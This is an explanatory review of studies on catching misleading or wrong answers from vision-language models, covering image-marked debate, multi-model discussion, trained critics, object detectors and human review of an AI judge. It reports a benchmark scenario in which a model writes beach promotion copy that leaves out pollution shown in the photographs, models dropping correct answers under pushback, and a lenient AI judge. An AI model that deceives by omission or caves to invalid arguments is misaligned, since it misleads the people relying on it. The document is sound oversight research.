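In one of the benchmark's scenarios, a planner who fully trusts AI asks for text to promote a beach and supplies photographs that show pollution. The model describes only the attractive parts. Nine annotators refined such scenarios until the models they tried reliably misbehaved, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often models mislead people in ordinary use.

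In the debate, one model must argue that the answer is deceptive and another that it isn't. Each turn consists of an argument and some operations on the image. A debater can draw a box, zoom in, estimate distances or outline an object. The system applies these operations to the original image and adds the results to the transcript, which goes to the next debater and finally to the judge.

In an example from *Debate with Images*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an article about a photograph of a boy in a field and described him as gathering wild herbs. The accuser marked the wheat and the soil on the roots of the uprooted plants, and argued that the boy was weeding. The defender called the story creative licence, but the judge ruled it deceptive with 90% confidence. The marks show that the article was wrong about the photograph, but not that Claude had recognised the weeding, so the error could equally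 be a hallucination. A student model trained on the article would learn the false statement either way.

### How much the marks add

Fang and colleagues measured agreement with expert labels by accuracy and by Cohen's kappa. Correcting for chance matters here because the published error rates imply that about 71% of the labelled answers were deceptive. A judge that called everything deceptive would be right 71% of the time and have a kappa of 0. GPT-4o on its own called about 39% of the answers deceptive. Guessing at that rate would match the labels 45.2% of the time, so its accuracy of 61.5% gives

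$$\kappa = \frac{0.615 - 0.452}{1 - 0.452} \approx 0.30.$$

The table gives accuracy, then kappa, for each judge.

| Judge | Alone | Majority vote of three models | Debate in text only | Debate with marked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5%, 0.30 | 59.0%, 0.27 | 73.5%, 0.43 | 76.0%, 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8%, 0.48 | 80.0%, 0.52 | 79.9%, 0.46 | 82.2%, 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1%, 0.41 | 77.5%, 0.45 | 74.5%, 0.42 | 80.0%, 0.50 |
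| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.6%, 0.35 | 69.2%, 0.40 | 72.0%, 0.43 | 77.3%, 0.49 |

In the headline result, GPT-4o's kappa rose to 1.5 times its starting value and its accuracy to 1.25 times. But GPT-4o started from the lowest point, and most of its gain came from the debate itself rather than from the marks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full procedure reached the same kappa as a simple majority vote. Gemini's accuracy came within three points of the 85.05% that independent human raters reached when they checked the labels, but every judge's kappa was well below the raters' 0.66.

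Going by the scores, debate also made GPT-4o more likely to call an answer deceptive. It caught about 77% of deceptive answers, up from 50%, but it also wrongly flagged about 28% of honest ones, up from 10%. Changing the number of debaters on each side had a similar effect. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, accuracy was 79.4% with two accusers against one defender and 65.1% with one accuser against two defenders. The images and answers were the same, so the judge was partly responding to how many models argued for each side.

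The marks added 2.3 to 5.5 points of accuracy over text-only debate. They added only 0.5 to 2.2 points on HallusionBench, whose questions have fixed answers and can't be answered without the image. In two-round debates between two Qwen debaters, accuracy was 71.0% with no marks and 73.3% with zooming, but 68.4% when the debaters could use every tool.

Fang and colleagues explain the benefit as slower loss of information. Their inequality compares a debate with marks to one without:

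$$I(x; D_n) \ge I(x; D_n^{\text{text}}) + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \gamma^{\,n-k}\, I(x; E_k \mid D_{k-1})$$

$I$ is mutual information, or how much one thing reveals about another, $x$ is the image, $D_n$ is the transcript after $n$ rounds, $D_n^{\text{text}}$ is the transcript without marks, $E_k$ is the visual evidence from round $k$, and $\gamma$ is the share of information that survives each round. This is a reasonable account of the transcript, but the judge also has the original image, and a marked copy can't reveal anything about the scene that the original lacks. The marks must therefore help a judge that can see by directing its attention. They help it read details it overlooked, but not details it would misread at any size.

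### Discussion compared with voting

Discussion takes more computation than asking once, so a fair comparison is with other methods that use the same amount. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of discussion with simpler methods, using 500 questions from each of 13 datasets, six of which include images. In open discussion, three copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. In assigned opposition, one copy must challenge the other. In mixed-method discussion, three copies each reason in a different way. The main simpler method is self-consistency, which takes a vote among five independent answers from one model. The table gives average accuracy on the image datasets.

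| Model | One direct answer | Vote among five | Open discussion | Assigned opposition | Mixed-method discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 44.2% | 47.6% | 39.0% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 19.0% | 16.8% | 22.0% | 21.4% | 25.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| InternVL3-14B | 49.4% | 50.5% | 52.6% | 49.8% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3% | 39.9% | 43.7% | 37.9% | 44.4% |

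(For InternVL3-14B, the six scores listed for open discussion average 54.1% rather than the 52.6% that the paper prints.)

Mixed-method discussion did best with every model, beating the vote by 5.1 points on average. About half of that lead comes from PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 45.4% of these right when answering directly but only 26.0% when reasoning step by step. The vote used five step-by-step answers, while mixed-method discussion always includes one copy that answers directly. A vote among direct answers would have been a stronger baseline. Without PathVQA, the lead shrinks to 2.5 points, and more than half of that comes from LLaVA-NeXT, the weakest model.

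Li and colleagues conclude that discussion uses far more tokens and time for limited gains. Mixed-method discussion, for example, runs three copies of the model over three rounds, and each copy has to read the earlier answers as well as write its own. Comparisons at equal compute have had mixed results. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites one in which debate or other ways of combining answers did better at some compute budgets and self-consistency did better at others.

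On three image datasets, an open discussion among different models averaged 61.9%, compared with 62.6% for the best team of identical models and 29.3% for the worst. The mixed team lost little from having a weak member, but it did not beat the best single-model team, even though different models should make more varied mistakes than copies of one model. The panels of judges described earlier showed a similar pattern. Extra rounds of discussion helped little. Li and colleagues recommend adding participants instead, but their evidence from image tasks is thin. On MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66.6% with two participants, 66.4% with five and 70.2% with six.

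### When models abandon correct answers

Suppose a model answers a share $p$ of questions correctly, and discussion corrects a share $a$ of its wrong answers but spoils a share $b$ of its right ones. Accuracy afterwards is

$$p' = p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a,$$

so discussion helps only if $a/b$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$. A model that is right 80% of the time must correct its errors at more than four times the rate at which it spoils correct answers. If it corrects 10% and spoils 5%, its accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

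Assigned opposition makes such losses more likely, because a model that must oppose a correct answer has to argue for a wrong one. On MME, a set of yes-or-no questions, InternVL3-8B scored 85.0% when it answered directly and 50.2% under assigned opposition, about the same as guessing. Stronger models handled opposition better, and InternVL3-14B's average across the six datasets rose slightly. In earlier work that Qian reviews, models also gave up correct answers when a partner pushed back with invalid arguments, weaker models yielded to more assertive ones, and groups of similar models settled on whatever answer most of them started with.

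Persuasion is still a smaller problem than shared mistakes. Li and colleagues examined 100 failed discussions by hand, and in 65 of them the participants had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, a correct answer came up but was not selected as the final one. That leaves at most 18 in which a participant gave up a correct answer to join the others, and some of those failed because the discussion lost focus. Making participants more or less willing to yield would not fix the mistakes they share.

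More recent models may rarely change their answers. In experiments published in September 2026, Qian had GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling discuss 50 opinion questions in text, with instructions to be friendly in some turns and hostile in others. Participants reported strong agreement with each other in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones. Yet in 92.2–96.6% of cases, a participant chose the same option in its last answer as in its first.

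Under hostile instructions, pairs of different models reported leaning towards disagreement in 43.7% of replies, compared with 12.0% for pairs of identical models. But the mixed pairs switched options only slightly more often, in 4.8% of turns compared with 4.1%. The experiment used opinion questions, which have no correct answer, so it can't show whether the changes were improvements, and models may change their answers more readily when asked what a photograph shows. It does show that disagreement in a transcript is poor evidence that a model changed its answer. To find out whether cross-checking works, a developer has to compare the answers before and after.

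### A critic trained on planted errors

Another approach is to train a model specifically to find faults. *Critic-V*, by Zhang, Lei and colleagues, pairs a student model that answers questions about images with a critic model that comments on its reasoning. The student then revises its answer, and the exchange continues until the critic accepts the answer or the round limit is reached.

To train the critic, they had GPT-4o insert between one and five false details into correct answers. One correct answer described a man and his dog sharing a meal at a small table, and GPT-4o added a robot waiter. Three other models then tried to list the errors. The researchers scored each list by its Jaccard index, plus a weighted rating from GPT-4o:

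$$J(G, C) = \frac{|G \cap C|}{|G \cup C|}$$

$G$ is the set of planted errors and $C$ the set that the critique names. If there are three planted errors, a critique that names two of them and nothing else scores 2/3. One that names all three but also names three errors that aren't there scores 3/6, so the measure discourages a critic from objecting to everything. The researchers turned the scores into preference pairs and trained Qwen2-VL-7B on them with DPO.

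The critic raised DeepSeek-VL-7B's score by an average of 6.9 points over eight benchmarks and LLaVA-1.5-7B's by 8.1. Qwen2-VL-7B, the model the critic was made from, gained an average of 3.2 points. Its MathVista score rose from 61.4 to 73.2, but its MMStar score fell from 60.7 to 56.2. The smaller average gain is what one would expect if a critic is less useful to a student that makes the same mistakes. However, Qwen2-VL-7B was also the strongest of the three students, so the other two may have gained more simply because their feedback came from a better model.

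The training method also limits the critic's independence, because it teaches the critic to find errors that GPT-4o inserted, such as the robot waiter. If Qwen2-VL-7B tends to mistake a tea tin for a kettle, this training won't necessarily correct that, and the critic may approve the same mistake in the student's answer.

### Vision tools that check for objects

An object detector provides a more independent check, because it locates objects without generating a description in which each word affects the likelihood of the next. In *VL-GenRM*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025) used two detectors, GroundingDINO and Detectron2, to build training data for a judge. They compare the usual practice, in which strong models label the data used to train strong models, to a snake eating its tail, and argue that only outside knowledge can break the cycle.

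First, a weak vision-language model writes an answer that is likely to be bad. A language model lists the objects in the answer, and the detectors list the objects in the image. If the answer mentions a kettle and the detectors don't find one, the answer enters the training data as a hallucination. A larger model reviews the remaining answers, because some may be correct. Swapping objects in good answers produces more bad examples. Qwen2-VL-72B then writes critiques using the detectors' list, and the judge learns to write a critique before giving its verdict. RLAIF-V's yes-or-no questions also isolate single claims, but a general vision-language model answers them.

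The evidence for the detectors is mixed. With a Qwen judge, verified pairs raised accuracy on the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench from 70.1% to 78.2%. With an InternVL judge, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.6%. The finished Qwen judge reached 82.4% on hallucination but only 58.8% on reasoning, where a list of objects helps little. Two extra rounds of training on the judge's own critiques raised its hallucination score from 78.5% to 83.6% but lowered its reasoning score from 62.3% to 57.9%. Using the judge to choose the best of 16 answers improved three students by an average of only 0.9 points.

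The table compares how independent these checks are of the student.

| Check | What it shares with the student | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the student | Everything except chance variation | Mistakes the student makes every time |
| Models from other families | Often training data, and many mistakes | Mistakes common to current models |
| Critic-V's critic | Its starting weights, if the student is Qwen2-VL-7B | Errors unlike those GPT-4o planted |
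| VL-GenRM's detectors | Little, though language models prepare their questions and interpret their answers | Wrong relations, faulty reasoning, objects they can't detect |

Here, the more independent a checker is of the student, the fewer kinds of answers it can judge. The detectors are the least likely to repeat the student's mistake about the kettle, but they can't judge whether an explanation follows from a chart. VL-GenRM also uses them only to prepare the training data. The judge that later grades answers is a vision-language model working alone, and it can miss the same things as any other.

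### People checking an AI judge

Developers can also ask people to review a judge's scores. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well this works by planting errors in the scores. Its judge, built on Gemini 3 Flash, watches teaching videos and scores them from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and visual design. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos by themselves. They then received the judge's scores and reasons, marked how much they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers warned them that the judge could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some scores were deliberately false.

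The test included 26 valid planted errors, each at least two points away from the judge's real score. An error counted as caught if the expert's agreement was 1 or 2 out of 5.

| Type of score | Share that experts rejected |
|---|---|
| All planted errors | 44% |
| Praise that was too high | 51% |
| Criticism that was too harsh | 40% |
| Planted error of 2 points | 29% |
| Planted error of 3 points | 41% |
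| Planted error of 4 points | 55% |
| Correct scores (false alarms) | 10% |

The experts could somewhat tell good scores from bad ones, agreeing less with a planted error than with a correct score 77% of the time. But they let through more than half of the planted errors, including nearly half of those that were wrong by the full width of the scale. Ordinary errors are probably harder to catch, because many are smaller than two points and the researchers had dropped planted errors that required outside knowledge to recognise. The test is small, and a single researcher who had read the AI's comments decided which scores were correct.

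Suppose a judge gives 1,000 grades and 100 are wrong. At these rates, reviewers would reject 44 of the wrong grades and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so two thirds of their objections would be mistaken. The other 56 wrong grades would pass. Review would be a useful safeguard but far from a guarantee, since it would reduce the error rate among accepted grades only from 10% to 6.5%.

Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different things. In a video about cell division, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI judge caught the error. People also become less independent once they know the AI's opinion. After the experts saw the judge's scores, their agreement with one another rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence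 that the judge helps experts rate more consistently, but agreement would also rise if the experts had all moved towards the AI's scores, right or wrong. Their average error also fell, from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but by only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against standards that didn't involve the AI. The study had no comparison group that rated the videos twice without AI help.

The experts scored the work themselves before they saw the AI's scores, which seems to have protected them from its mistakes. They changed only 21% of their scores where the AI's was a planted error. Reviewers who see the AI's grade first have no judgement of their own to compare it with. Human attention is also most useful on visual questions, because this judge was most lenient there. It scored visual qualities 0.67 points too high on average, compared with 0.24 for qualities that depend on the transcript. A version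 built on a GPT model was hardly lenient on visual qualities on average, but like the first judge, it was too generous about factual accuracy.

Planted errors can also turn an unreliable review into a usable measurement. If reviewers reject a share $f$ of all grades, and planted errors have shown that they catch 44% of wrong grades and reject 10% of correct ones, the true share of wrong grades $e$ follows from

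$$f = 0.44\,e + 0.10\,(1-e), \qquad e = \frac{f - 0.10}{0.34}.$$

A 17% rejection rate would therefore imply that about 21% of the grades are wrong, assuming reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones. Developers could make this estimate from a random sample to decide whether a judge's grades are good enough to train on, even though the reviewers would miss most of the individual mistakes.
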